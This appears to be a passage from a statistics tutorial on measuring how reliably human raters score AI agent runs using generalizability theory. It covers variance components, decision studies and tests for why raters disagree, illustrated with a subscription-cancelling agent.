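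Before calculating anything, a project has to decide which raters it would accept. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial that uses simulated scores from language models, treats reworded rating instructions as an acceptable version of the same measurement, but instructions with an added criterion as a different measurement. By the same reasoning, a project should not average the scores of a rater who goes by the words of a request with those of a rater who goes by what the user meant.

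### Five runs and three raters

Suppose Dana, Eli and Farah each score the same five runs for intent match on a scale from 1 to 5. In run four, the agent cancelled the tax program along with three subscriptions that the user had stopped using.

| Run | Dana | Eli | Farah | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.67 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.00 |
| 4 (subscriptions) | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3.00 |
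| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Average | 3.40 | 2.20 | 3.40 | 3.00 |

Each score is the sum of four parts: the overall average, the run's distance from it, the rater's distance from it, and a remainder. Dana's 5 for run four is 3 + 0 + 0.4 + 1.6. The run is average, Dana is slightly generous, and the other 1.6 points are specific to Dana's scoring of this run. The remainder includes both real differences of opinion about a run and slips, and one score per rater and run is not enough to tell them apart.

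The next step is to calculate a mean square for each source. For n = 5 runs and R = 3 raters:

MS(run) = R × Σ(run average − overall average)² / (n − 1) = 3 × 7.556 / 4 = 5.667

MS(rater) = n × Σ(rater average − overall average)² / (R − 1) = 5 × 0.96 / 2 = 2.400

MS(rest) = Σ(remainder)² / [(n − 1)(R − 1)] = 6.533 / 8 = 0.817

The mean square for runs overstates how much the runs differ. Even if all five were equally good, their averages would vary a little because each one includes three remainders. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, derives the value that each mean square would have on average over many such studies. For runs it is the rest component plus R times the run component, for raters it is the rest component plus n times the rater component, and for the rest it is the rest component alone. Setting the observed values equal to these and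 solving gives

run = (5.667 − 0.817) / 3 = 1.617

rater = (2.400 − 0.817) / 5 = 0.317

rest = 0.817

The total variation is 2.75, of which about 59 per cent comes from differences between runs, 12 per cent from differences in strictness, and 30 per cent from everything else.

### Comparing runs, or judging each one alone

Strictness counts as an error for some purposes and not for others. If the same raters score every run and the project only wants to know which runs are better, Eli's strictness does no harm, because it lowers all the scores by the same amount. The *relative coefficient*, which textbooks call the generalizability coefficient, therefore leaves it out:

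1.617 / (1.617 + 0.817) = 0.664

Now suppose that a run needs a score of at least 4 to count as a success. Run two succeeds if Dana or Farah rates it and fails if Eli does. Strictness also matters when different people score different runs, since a run can then do badly just because Eli got it. The *absolute coefficient*, or dependability coefficient, counts it as error:

1.617 / (1.617 + 0.317 + 0.817) = 0.588

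For a single rater's score, the relative and absolute coefficients equal the intraclass correlations ICC(3,1) and ICC(2,1), respectively. Most uses of agent labels call for the absolute coefficient, because a label that trains an agent or tests an automatic judge has to be right on its own, whoever gave it. A comparison between two agents can use the relative coefficient only if the same raters score both agents' runs.

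The standard error of a single score is the square root of the error variance, here √(0.317 + 0.817), or about one point on the five-point scale.

The squared remainders add up to 6.533, and run four accounts for 4.56 of that, or 70 per cent. None of the raters gave it a 3, although its average of 3 makes it look middling. Dropping run four would raise the relative coefficient from 0.66 to 0.95 and the absolute one from 0.59 to 0.79, but the raters would be no better, and the project would have removed the run that most needs discussion. The project should therefore list the remainders for each run before concluding that its raters are moderately inconsistent about everything.

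A large remainder can also follow a pattern. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated an AI system's replies about mental health, and the pooled ICC(2,1) was only 0.269. When one expert gave a high score, the others tended to give a low one.

Five runs and three raters are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few for a real study. With so few, the 95 per cent interval for the relative coefficient runs from 0.11 to 0.95. Estimates of the rater components are especially uncertain because their precision depends on the number of raters, however many runs each one scores. Kishore's simulation had 7,200 scores but only three language models as raters, and its component for the models' strictness was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

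### Adding the criteria

When raters also score several criteria separately, the variation has seven components. The invented values below describe raters who score every run on every criterion.

| Source | Component | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 0.40 | 31% | Some runs are better than others, averaged over all raters and criteria |
| Rater | 0.08 | 6% | Some raters are stricter than others about everything |
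| Criterion | 0.05 | 4% | Some criteria are harder to meet than others |
| Run by rater | 0.20 | 15% | Raters have different overall opinions of particular runs |
| Run by criterion | 0.12 | 9% | Runs have different strengths and weaknesses |
| Rater by criterion | 0.03 | 2% | Some raters are stricter about particular criteria |
| Rest | 0.42 | 32% | One rater's view of one criterion in one run, and slips |

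The run-by-criterion component can be large even when raters agree perfectly. An agent might cancel the right services but also change the user's email settings, and every rater might give it a 5 for the cancellations and a 1 for side effects. The rater-by-criterion component could be large if, for example, Eli is harsher than the other raters about side effects in every run but no harsher on the other criteria. That is often easy to fix, because someone can show him how the others apply the criterion.

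The run-by-rater component covers a rater's opinion of a particular run that carries over from one criterion to the next. If Dana likes a run and marks it up on every criterion, her scores add to this component. A halo effect would appear here only if raters form different impressions of the run. If the agent's confident closing message impresses all of them equally, it raises the run component instead and looks like a real difference in quality.

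Kishore built a similar flaw into the simulated data. The language models gave higher scores to longer texts, even when the simulated human raters did not rate them higher. The models' scores were still highly reliable and agreed well with the human scores, because a shared bias toward length makes scores more consistent. The bias showed up only when Kishore tested whether the difference between the models' scores and the human scores grew with length. A large run component therefore doesn't prove that the scores are valid.

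For one rater's score on one criterion, the relative coefficient is the run component divided by the sum of all the components that involve runs:

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.12 + 0.42) = 0.35

A project that collected scores on only one criterion could not separate the run component from the run-by-criterion component. Its estimates would be 0.40 + 0.12 = 0.52 for runs and 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62 for the rest, which give a higher coefficient of 0.46. That coefficient is correct for the chosen criterion but overstates how well the score would represent the run on other criteria.

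The same thing can happen with tasks, and the difference can be much larger. Brennan's *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* analyses a Californian science test in which students did five practical tasks, such as finding out why fish were dying in a lake, and three raters scored all the results. The variance component for raters was 0.003, and the student-by-rater component was zero. But the student-by-task component was 0.493, larger than the component for students themselves (0.298), because students who did well on one task often did badly on another. By Brennan's formulas, two raters' scores for the same task would correlate at about 0.84, but one rater's score on one task has a relative coefficient of only 0.32 as a measure of a student's general ability. Agreement among raters about how an agent handled one request may likewise be little guide to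 how it handles others.

### Who scores what

In a *crossed* design, every rater scores every run on every criterion. Im's study of customer-service agents was crossed, since both raters answered all three questions about all 120 runs. In a *nested* design, each run has its own raters. If a project sends every run to three new people, it can't tell whether a low score came from a strict rater or from one who had a low opinion of that run, because it has no other scores from that person. The rater and residual components merge into one, so the project can calculate the absolute coefficient but not the relative one. With the figures for Dana, Eli and Farah, the merged component would be 0.317 + 0.817 = 1.133.

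Many projects fall in between. Some give each task its own team of raters, who score every agent's attempt at it. Brennan shows that this design has five components instead of seven, because a team's strictness can't be separated from its members' views of the particular task. Others, like the phone-agent study by Wang and colleagues, divide the runs among a pool of raters so that a few raters score each run. Statistical software can still estimate the components from such incomplete data if the raters' runs overlap. If one group of raters scores only Monday's runs and another only Tuesday's, there is no way to tell whether Monday's group was stricter or had worse runs. A small batch that every rater scores can therefore reveal more about the sources of disagreement than a much larger batch divided among them.

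Researchers also have to state whether each facet is *random* or *fixed*. A facet is random if the raters or criteria in the study stand for others that would also have been acceptable, and fixed if they are the only ones that matter. Raters of agents are nearly always random, because next month's raters may be different people, but criteria could be either. Huebner, Skar and Huang discuss the same choice in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* for 419 texts by schoolchildren, which two raters scored on eight scales such as organization, vocabulary and spelling. The scales are fixed if they cover everything that makes a text good, and random if someone with a different theory of writing could reasonably have chosen others.

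The choice changes the result. Suppose one rater scores five criteria and the project averages them, using the seven components above. If the criteria are random, the run-by-criterion component counts as error, and the relative coefficient is

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.12/5 + 0.42/5) = 0.565

If they are fixed, the way a run does on these five criteria is part of what the project wants to measure, so 0.12/5 moves to the top of the fraction as well:

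(0.40 + 0.12/5) / (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.12/5 + 0.42/5) = 0.599

The scores are the same, but the second figure supports only a claim about those five criteria. Another rubric writer would probably have produced a different list, so for intent match it is safer to treat the criteria as random unless the requester has confirmed that they cover what she meant.

### One run per task

Suppose each of the five runs in the table is an attempt at a different task. The run component of 1.617 may then arise because some tasks are harder than others, or because the agent did unusually well or badly on some attempts. If the agent tried the subscriptions task again, for example, it might ask about the tax program before cancelling it. With only one attempt at each task, we can't separate the difficulty of the task from the quality of the attempt.

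An agent's attempts at the same task vary too much in quality to ignore. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same agent configurations on four tasks. In 42 per cent of cases, a configuration finished the task in some runs but not in others, and for one task the figure was 72 per cent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that a success rate based on one run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used.

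The solution is to have the agent attempt each task several times and have the same raters score every attempt. Attempts are then nested in tasks, so the analysis can estimate separate variance components for tasks and for attempts within a task. It can also separate disagreements between raters that recur in every attempt at a task from those that arise in a single attempt.

*EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, uses repetition in this way. It splits the variation in scores among the scenario, the attempt and the automatic judge, and finds that the judge contributes very little. However, this measures only how much the judge's scores vary when it scores the same thing again, while a rater component would show how much different judges disagree. In Kishore's simulation, repeated scores from the same model with the same instructions had an alpha of about 0.93, but the relative coefficient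 was 0.74 once other models and other wordings counted as acceptable.

When several agents attempt the same tasks, a project may want to measure the agents instead of the runs. The components then have to show whether one agent is better than another across tasks, and differences between runs by the same agent count as error. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,859 runs from 22 agent benchmarks. Each agent was a language model combined with a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. The benchmarks ranked complete agents very reliably, with relative coefficients from 0.935 to 0.994. For ranking the underlying models, whichever scaffold they used, the coefficients ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Scores that are excellent evidence for choosing which agent to buy can therefore be poor evidence of which model is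 better.

### Negative estimates and yes/no labels

An estimate of a variance can be negative, even though a variance can't. In the lopsided batch from earlier, Ana and Ben each passed 90 of 100 runs. Their averages are identical, so the mean square for raters is 0. The mean square for the rest is 0.0505, and the formula gives a rater component of (0 − 0.0505) / 100, or about −0.0005. The estimate is negative because the formula subtracts the difference expected by chance between two equally strict raters, and Ana and Ben differed by less than that.

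The usual remedy, which Shavelson and Webb trace to the 1972 book, is to replace a negative estimate with zero. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, still does so. This introduces a bias, because it removes errors below zero but leaves errors above zero. A zero can also suggest that the facet has no effect. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) points out that a negative estimate means only that the design could not separate the facet from noise. Ana and Ben may be equally strict, but two raters give almost no information about how much raters in general differ. A project should report which estimates were negative. Bayesian methods avoid the problem by ruling out negative values from the start.

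Yes/no labels cause a different problem because they discard information. Suppose Dana, Eli and Farah had passed every run they scored 4 or 5 and failed the rest. Run two would then have two passes and a fail, though Eli's 3 was only one point below Dana's 4. The relative coefficient would drop from 0.66 to 0.56 and the absolute one from 0.59 to 0.53.

The simplest way to analyse yes/no labels is to treat them as the numbers 1 and 0 and use the same formulas. The result then behaves like kappa. For Ana and Ben, the relative coefficient is 0.80 in the even batch and 0.44 in the lopsided one, the same as Cohen's kappa. The AIMS Lab chapter explains part of the reason. If raters would pass a run with probability P, the variance of a single label is P(1 − P), which is greatest when P is one half. The noise in a label therefore depends on how good the run is, but the standard analysis assumes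 it is the same for every run.

Hardy and colleagues instead use a logistic model, which assumes that each yes or no comes from an underlying score on an unlimited scale. The runs, raters and other facets add to or subtract from that score, and the noise has a fixed variance of π²/3 (about 3.29). This model suits batches in which nearly all runs succeed or nearly all fail. But its coefficient describes the underlying scores, not the labels, so it is not comparable with kappa or with a coefficient from the simpler method, and researchers have to report which scale they used.

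Neither method can separate a difference of opinion from a slip if each rater labels each run only once. To separate them, the same rater would have to label the same run more than once, far enough apart that they don't remember the first label.

### Success ratings of real coding sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers used coding agents for their own work. Two of the researchers read 90 of these sessions, along with a summary of the agent's actions, and separately rated the success of each from 0 to 100. The programmers themselves did not rate the sessions.

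The raters put the sessions in a similar order but gave them quite different scores. The rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.757. ICC(2,1) was 0.503, which means only about half the variation in a single rating came from differences between sessions.

One possible cause is that the raters differ in strictness, which a rank correlation ignores and ICC(2,1) counts as error. The difference would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. If the raters were otherwise as consistent as a correlation of 0.757 implies, their average ratings would need to be about one standard deviation apart.

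*Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) reports a gap of that kind. Three people rated, from 1 to 5, how well emojis chosen by eight language models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. The raters' averages were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Correlations between pairs of raters were low, at 0.17 or 0.18, and ICC(2,1) was lower still, at 0.116. Because everyone had rated everything, the researchers could split up the variation. Differences in strictness accounted for 29.1 per cent, differing opinions of particular sentences for 22.9 per cent, and the sentences themselves for only 7.3 per cent. Leaving out one rater changed the top-ranked model in two of the three cases.

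The two raters of the coding sessions may also have used the scale differently. One might have given failed sessions 10 and successful ones 90, while the other gave them 50 and 95. They would then rank the sessions identically but differ by 40 points on the failures. This can easily happen on a scale from 0 to 100 unless raters are told what a 50 means.

The third possible cause is that most sessions went well. Across the 100 sessions that the two people rated, including ten they had used to develop the instructions, the average rating was 78.3, and 88 sessions averaged at least 50. When sessions differ less, the same amount of error makes up a larger share of the variation, as in the lopsided batch. If the run component for Dana, Eli and Farah had been 0.40 instead of 1.617 and their errors had stayed the same, the relative coefficient would have been 0.33 and the absolute one 0.26. A few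 sessions on which the raters differed by 50 points or more would also lower an ICC more than a rank correlation, because an ICC depends on squared differences in points.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an extreme case of narrow spread. Two language models rated messages from a group discussion. For some qualities, such as respect for groups, they usually gave exactly the same score, but the ICC was still fairly low. Brennan notes that someone who mainly needs accurate individual scores may care more about the standard error than about a reliability coefficient, since only the coefficient depends on how much the things being scored differ.

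We can't tell from the published figures for the coding sessions which cause matters most. Each rater's average and standard deviation would show differences in strictness and scale use, and ICC(3,1) would show how much agreement improves when differences in strictness are ignored. Baumann and colleagues report ICC(3,1) for the comparison between automatic judges and people, but not for the comparison between the two people. The 0.503 comes from the two people's independent ratings, before they discussed the sessions on which they differed by more than 20 points.

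As of December 2026, no published G study appears to cover people's judgments of whether an agent did what its user meant. Among the nearest studies, Hardy and colleagues studied agents but used automatic pass/fail results instead of human raters. Sadab and Sakhawat had human raters but no agents, and *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) compared human and AI raters of essays. Baumann and colleagues had people rate agents' work, but only once per session and on a single scale. Im's data come closest to the right design and would allow a first estimate of all seven components, but they include only two raters, too few to show how much raters in general differ in strictness.

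## Deciding how many raters, tasks and criteria are enough

Once a project has estimated its variance components, it can calculate how reliable a different design would be before paying for it. This is a *D study*, short for decision study. Averaging over several raters divides every error component that involves raters by the number of raters, and criteria and tasks work the same way. If R raters each score every run on C criteria,

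relative error = run-by-rater / R + run-by-criterion / C + rest / (R × C)

absolute error = relative error + rater / R + criterion / C + rater-by-criterion / (R × C)

The relative coefficient is the run component divided by the sum of the run component and the relative error. The absolute coefficient uses the absolute error instead.

### Twelve judgments of one run

Suppose a project can collect twelve judgments per run, each one rater's score on one criterion. The seven invented components are 0.40 for runs, 0.08 for raters, 0.05 for criteria, 0.20 for run by rater, 0.12 for run by criterion, 0.03 for rater by criterion and 0.42 for the rest. With three raters and four criteria, the relative error is 0.20/3 + 0.12/4 + 0.42/12 = 0.132, so the relative coefficient is 0.40/0.532 = 0.75. The last column of the table assumes a rater needs 20 minutes to go through a run and one more minute for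 each criterion.

| Raters | Criteria | Relative coefficient | Absolute coefficient | Rater time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 32 minutes |
| 2 | 6 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 52 minutes |
| 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 72 minutes |
| 4 | 3 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 92 minutes |
| 6 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 132 minutes |
| 12 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 252 minutes |

One rater with twelve criteria does worst because the rater's overall opinion of the run affects all twelve scores. Even with unlimited criteria, one rater could not exceed 0.40/0.60 = 0.67. Using twelve raters with one criterion is also a problem because a run can do well on that criterion and badly on others. For a fixed number of judgments, the best ratio of raters to criteria is the ratio of the run-by-rater component to the run-by-criterion component, here 0.20 to 0.12, or five to three.

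That ratio leaves out the time each rater spends going through a run, which makes adding a rater take much longer than adding a criterion. Going from three raters to six nearly doubles the time and raises the relative coefficient by less than 0.01. In 96 minutes per run, a project could have four raters score four criteria (0.79) or three raters score twelve (0.82). The second option is better only if the project can find twelve criteria that belong in the rubric. A project that pads the list may add requirements the user never had, as the automatic judge built by Rosset and colleagues did at first.

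The standard error shows how far off a particular score might be, which a coefficient of 0.75 doesn't. For three raters and four criteria it is 0.42, so a run's average is usually within about 0.8 points of its universe score. If the pass mark is 4 on a five-point scale, a run that averages 4.2 could easily have a universe score below 4. Getting within half a point would take about eleven raters and six criteria. Few projects can do that for every run, but they could add raters for runs close to the pass mark.

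### Which agent is better?

Many projects label runs to compare agents, and then a mistake about one run matters less because it is averaged with many others. Suppose several agents attempt the same tasks once each, and the same raters label all their runs yes or no. Differences in task difficulty and in raters' strictness then affect every agent equally and cancel out. These invented components are left:

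| Source | Component | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.010 | Some agents succeed more often than others |
| Agent by task | 0.100 | Agents do well on different tasks, and have lucky and unlucky attempts |
| Agent by rater | 0.0002 | Some raters are kinder to particular agents |
| Rest | 0.047 | A rater's view of one run, and slips |

The square root of a component gives the typical size of the effect. Agents' success rates typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points, and a rater typically favours or penalizes a particular agent by 1.4 points. With T tasks and R raters who judge every run, the relative coefficient is

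agent / (agent + agent-by-task / T + agent-by-rater / R + rest / (T × R))

With 300 judgments per agent, the coefficient is 0.89 if three raters all judge the same 100 tasks, and 0.94 if one rater judges 300 tasks. It rises to 0.95 if three raters divide the 300 tasks among themselves and each judges every agent's attempt at 100 of them, because the raters' preferences for particular agents also partly average out.

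Judging single runs needs more raters, while comparing agents usually needs more tasks. Brennan's analysis of a Californian science test shows the benefit of more tasks, although it compared students, not agents. The relative coefficient was 0.73 with three raters and five tasks, but 0.82 with one rater and ten tasks, which required a third fewer scores.

Evidence from translation supports this. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, collected nearly 140,000 ratings of machine-translated segments from professional translators. They used these ratings to simulate many small studies and checked how often a repeat would confirm every significant difference between systems. Rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. Rankings were also more stable when the same person rated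 every system's translation of a document. In one of the two language pairs, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations to raters freely. The raters were experts, and no translation had more than three ratings, so these results may not hold for untrained raters or larger panels.

An evaluation can need more tasks than researchers first expect. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020), which reviews research on testing search engines, reports that early advice was to use 25 to 50 search topics. Later studies recommended nearly 150, or even hundreds, and one that used test theory found most existing collections too small.

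### When more tasks are not the answer

One rater with 300 tasks is a poor choice if raters have strong preferences among agents. Some raters may favor an agent because its closing messages sound confident. In the invented case, three raters with 100 tasks are better once the agent-by-rater component exceeds 0.001, which corresponds to a typical preference of about three percentage points. If the component were 0.002, the coefficient would be 0.80 for one rater with 300 tasks, 0.85 for three raters with 100 tasks, and 0.90 for 300 tasks divided among three raters.

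Tasks can also cost more than judgments, since someone has to build each one and every agent has to attempt it. With these components, a second rater per run is worthwhile only if an extra task costs more than about four times as much per agent as an extra judgment. This threshold is twice the agent-by-task component divided by the rest.

More tasks also help little if the main uncertainty comes from something else. When Hardy and colleagues projected how reliably agent benchmarks would rank the underlying models, even an unlimited number of similar tasks added at most about 0.10 to any benchmark's coefficient. For Online-Mind2Web, a test of web agents, the coefficient would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153, because researchers had tried only two scaffolds and the ranking of models depended heavily on the scaffold. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks raised the projected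 coefficient from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running all nine in full cost over $47,000, but running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and still give about 0.71. Programs scored these tasks, so human raters would add to the cost.

If the goal is to estimate an agent's actual success rate, the raters' strictness no longer cancels out. One rater who labels 10,000 runs gives a very precise estimate of how often that rater is satisfied. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) demonstrates this using AI judges that compare two chatbots' answers. Messing calculated 95 per cent confidence intervals from one judge with one wording of the instructions, and checked how often they contained the average over three judges and five wordings. With 100 comparisons, the intervals contained that average about as often as they should, but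 with 2,000 they did so only 78 per cent of the time, because the extra data narrowed the interval around one judge's opinion.

Some researchers have found that collecting more ratings per item is better than rating more items, even for comparing systems. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, for a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item can make a comparison easier to reproduce. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, found that the best number of ratings per item varied widely. Comparing two simulated models by how well they matched people's majority labels took one rating per item for a set of social-media comments, but 40 for conversations rated for safety.

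These studies measure how well a model reproduces a population's opinions, so they need many people per item to estimate those opinions. Because Pandita and colleagues created the worse model by changing responses at random, it also lacked the item-specific weaknesses that extra tasks average out. Real agents have such weaknesses, and intent match depends on what one requester meant, so these results are a weak reason to prefer more raters when comparing agents.

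A project can raise its coefficient by choosing nearly identical tasks, since agents will then rank similarly on all of them. Brennan warns that this makes scores more reliable but less valid. An agent that cancels subscriptions well on 300 similar accounts may still be bad at booking travel.

### What a second or third rater adds

The first extra rater usually helps most. Kishore simulated three people rating how appropriately language learners had asked a professor for more time. The variance components were 0.871 for the responses, 0.145 for raters and 0.391 for the rest. The relative coefficient is 0.871/(0.871 + 0.391) = 0.69 for one rater, and rises to 0.82 for two, 0.87 for three and 0.90 for four. The absolute coefficient, which also treats differences in raters' strictness as error, is 0.62 for one rater and 0.83 for three. The data are simulated, so they illustrate the method but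 are not evidence about real raters.

Asking the same rater again is less useful. In the same simulation, when one language model scored everything five times with the same instructions, its coefficient rose only from 0.74 to 0.78, while four scores from two models with two wordings each gave 0.88. Repeated scoring averages out a rater's slips but doesn't change their opinions, and the same should be true of people.

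*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* reports a D study with real raters. Thirty students of Chinese each wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails, and two people and seven AI models scored all 120 texts. With two tasks of each type and two raters, the relative coefficient was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters, which disagreed more about which students were better. A third rater raised either coefficient only slightly.

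For the same number of scores, adding tasks would improve reliability here about as much as adding raters. The published variance components give a predicted reliability of 0.82 for one person scoring eight texts per student and 0.81 for two people scoring four each. Adding tasks had a clearer advantage in the science test because its raters didn't differ in their overall opinions of particular students, whereas these two raters did. A project that labels agents' runs therefore can't assume that the science test's result applies to it.

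As in the science test, agreement between raters on a single text overstated how much that text showed about the student. Reliability between human raters was 0.750 for stories and 0.850 for emails, but as a measure of how well the student would do on other tasks of the same type, one rater's score had coefficients of only 0.566 for stories and 0.535 for emails.

Adding a rater can reduce reliability. For the emails, one person and one AI model together were more reliable than one person and two AI models. A plain average gave the two models two thirds of the weight, and their scores were less consistent than the person's. A project that mixes experts with less reliable raters should weight their scores by reliability.

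### How far to trust the projection

A D study depends on the components it starts from, and a small pilot may estimate some of them very badly. Suppose the pilot that produced the seven components had three raters. The estimate for differences in strictness was 0.08, but with three raters its 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 0.02 to 3.2. Across that interval, the absolute coefficient for a design with three raters and four criteria could range from 0.25 to 0.72. A value near 3.2 is hardly possible on a five-point scale, but the pilot does little to rule it out. If the pilot had ten raters, the coefficient would range from about 0.63 to 0.72.

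The relative coefficient is safer because it leaves out differences in how strict raters are, and its run-by-rater component is estimated from every run the raters share. Even so, two or three people may happen to have unusually similar or different opinions. A pilot should therefore use more raters than the final design, even if each scores fewer runs, and its projections should be reported as a range, not a single number.

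Messing also recommends a small pilot and shows how much it can save. In a safety test, going from one AI judge and one prompt wording to three of each cut the projected standard error by 49 per cent, at nine times the cost. A design with five wordings and eight repetitions cut it by only another 5 per cent, at 120 times the original cost.

### Errors that more raters cannot remove

Suppose each rater labels 94 per cent of runs correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the majority of three raters is correct on about 99 per cent of runs. But suppose 5 per cent of runs mislead everyone, as the cancelled tax program did, and raters make independent mistakes on only 1 per cent of the others. Each rater is still correct on 94 per cent of runs, but the majority is correct on only 95 per cent, even with a hundred raters.

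Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, a mathematical model of committees and other groups of judges, gives the general formula. If each rater's error has variance σ² and any two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error of k raters is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / k]

Adding raters reduces the error specific to each rater, but not the error they share. Twelve raters whose errors correlate at 0.9 provide only as much information as 1.1 independent raters.

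Researchers have measured this correlation among AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine language models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors were so similar that the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models like them could not raise this above about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges in a different test were worth about 3.5 independent votes.

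Kohli's figures for people are higher, between 4.0 and 5.8 across three sets of texts. But Kohli treated the majority label of 100 people as correct, so a mistake most people made would not count as an error. The figures therefore show little about the shared mistakes that matter most for intent match.

A D study has the same limitation, because a closing message that impresses every rater equally adds to the run component. If such messages accounted for 0.10 of the 0.40, the reliability would still approach 1 with enough raters and criteria, but a quarter of the variation in scores would be unrelated to what the requesters meant. Adding raters would not reveal this. A project that already has two or three raters per run may therefore learn more by asking some of the requesters whether the agent did what they meant.

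## Finding out why raters still disagree

Even with suitable raters, a tested rubric and several labels per run, people will still disagree about some runs. For Dana, Eli and Farah's five runs, the leftover variation was 0.817, which covers everything specific to one rater's score for one run. It can have four causes:

- *Slips:* a rater misreads a screen or clicks the wrong score.
- *Missing information:* a rater never sees something in the record that would have changed the score.
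- *Different readings:* raters see the same evidence but take the request to mean different things.
- *Different standards:* raters take the request the same way but disagree about how good a result has to be.

Adding raters averages out individual mistakes. But if half the raters interpret a request one way and half another, adding more only makes the average of the two interpretations more precise.

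Researchers usually sort the causes of disagreement by where they arise. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), for example, divides them among the data, the task design and the annotators. People who want better labels also need to know what would make their raters change their scores.

### Four tests

The raters first relabel the run after about two weeks, without seeing their old labels or anyone else's. If a rater changes the label, the original may have been a slip.

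Someone who knows the record then shows all the raters any passage that some of them missed, without telling them what to conclude from it, and the raters score the run again. This step has to come after the relabelling, which shows how much scores change when raters only take another look.

Next, each rater writes down what they think the requester wanted. It is better to collect this with the first label, because a rater asked weeks later may think of a reading that justifies their score. Finally, all the raters score the run under each reading, regardless of which one they prefer.

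| Test | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel after a delay | A rater's score changes | A slip, or no settled opinion |
| Show the missed evidence | Raters who had missed it change their scores | Missing information |
| Ask for the reading, then fix it | Raters name different readings, and their scores converge under each one | Different readings |
| Fix the reading | Scores still differ | Different standards |

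A team should relabel some randomly chosen runs as well as the disputed ones. Some disputes exist only because a rater made a careless mistake, and these will tend to disappear when the runs are relabeled. Careless mistakes will also create new disputes about runs the raters had agreed on, but a team that relabels only disputed runs will miss these new disputes and conclude that its raters have improved.

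### Testing run four

In run four, the agent cancelled the tax program as well as three unused subscriptions. Suppose the record includes the user's email about filing with the same program next year, and Dana skimmed past it. The tests might give these scores:

| Stage | Dana | Eli | Farah |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Two weeks later | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| After all three read the email | 5 | 2 | 2 |
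| If the user meant "services I haven't opened lately" | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| If the user meant "services I've given up" | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Dana gave the same 5 two weeks later, so it was not a slip. The email doesn't change her mind, because she thinks the user wanted to get rid of anything not opened lately, even a program the user planned to use next spring. Eli and Farah think the user meant services she had given up.

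When Dana scores the run using Eli's reading, her score drops to 3. Their different readings account for two of the three points between them. The remaining point comes from different standards. Dana thinks three correct cancellations out of four deserve a middling score, while Eli thinks cancelling something the user needs outweighs the other three.

The email changed nobody's mind about Dana's 5, but it still matters. Without it, a rater who shared Eli's reading might have assumed that the user had given up the tax program too. So everyone should see the evidence before the project settles on one reading. The tests explain the disagreement, but they don't show whether a request with two readings has a correct one.

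### Separating slips from lasting differences

If the raters relabel all five runs, the project can also split the 0.817. The difference between two scores from the same rater contains two random errors, so the variance of one error is half the average squared difference. Suppose about half of the fifteen scores move by one point and the rest stay the same. The average squared difference is then 0.5, and the variance of the random error is 0.25. (If everyone became stricter between the two rounds, the project has to subtract that shift first.) This leaves

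0.817 − 0.25 = 0.567

So about 69 per cent of the leftover variation comes from stable differences in how raters see particular runs. This estimate is rough because it is based on only fifteen pairs of scores, and the 95 per cent interval for the 0.25 is about 0.14 to 0.60.

The split also shows that adding a second rater improves reliability more here than collecting repeat scores from the same rater. Averaging infinitely many scores from one rater would remove the 0.25 and raise the relative coefficient from 0.66 to 0.74, but adding a single score from a second rater would raise it to 0.80.

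Yes/no labels need repeats even more. If half of a large group of raters pass a run, every rater might be wavering, or half might always pass it and half always fail it, or none might have an opinion and they pick at random because the form requires an answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that one yes/no label per rater cannot distinguish these cases.

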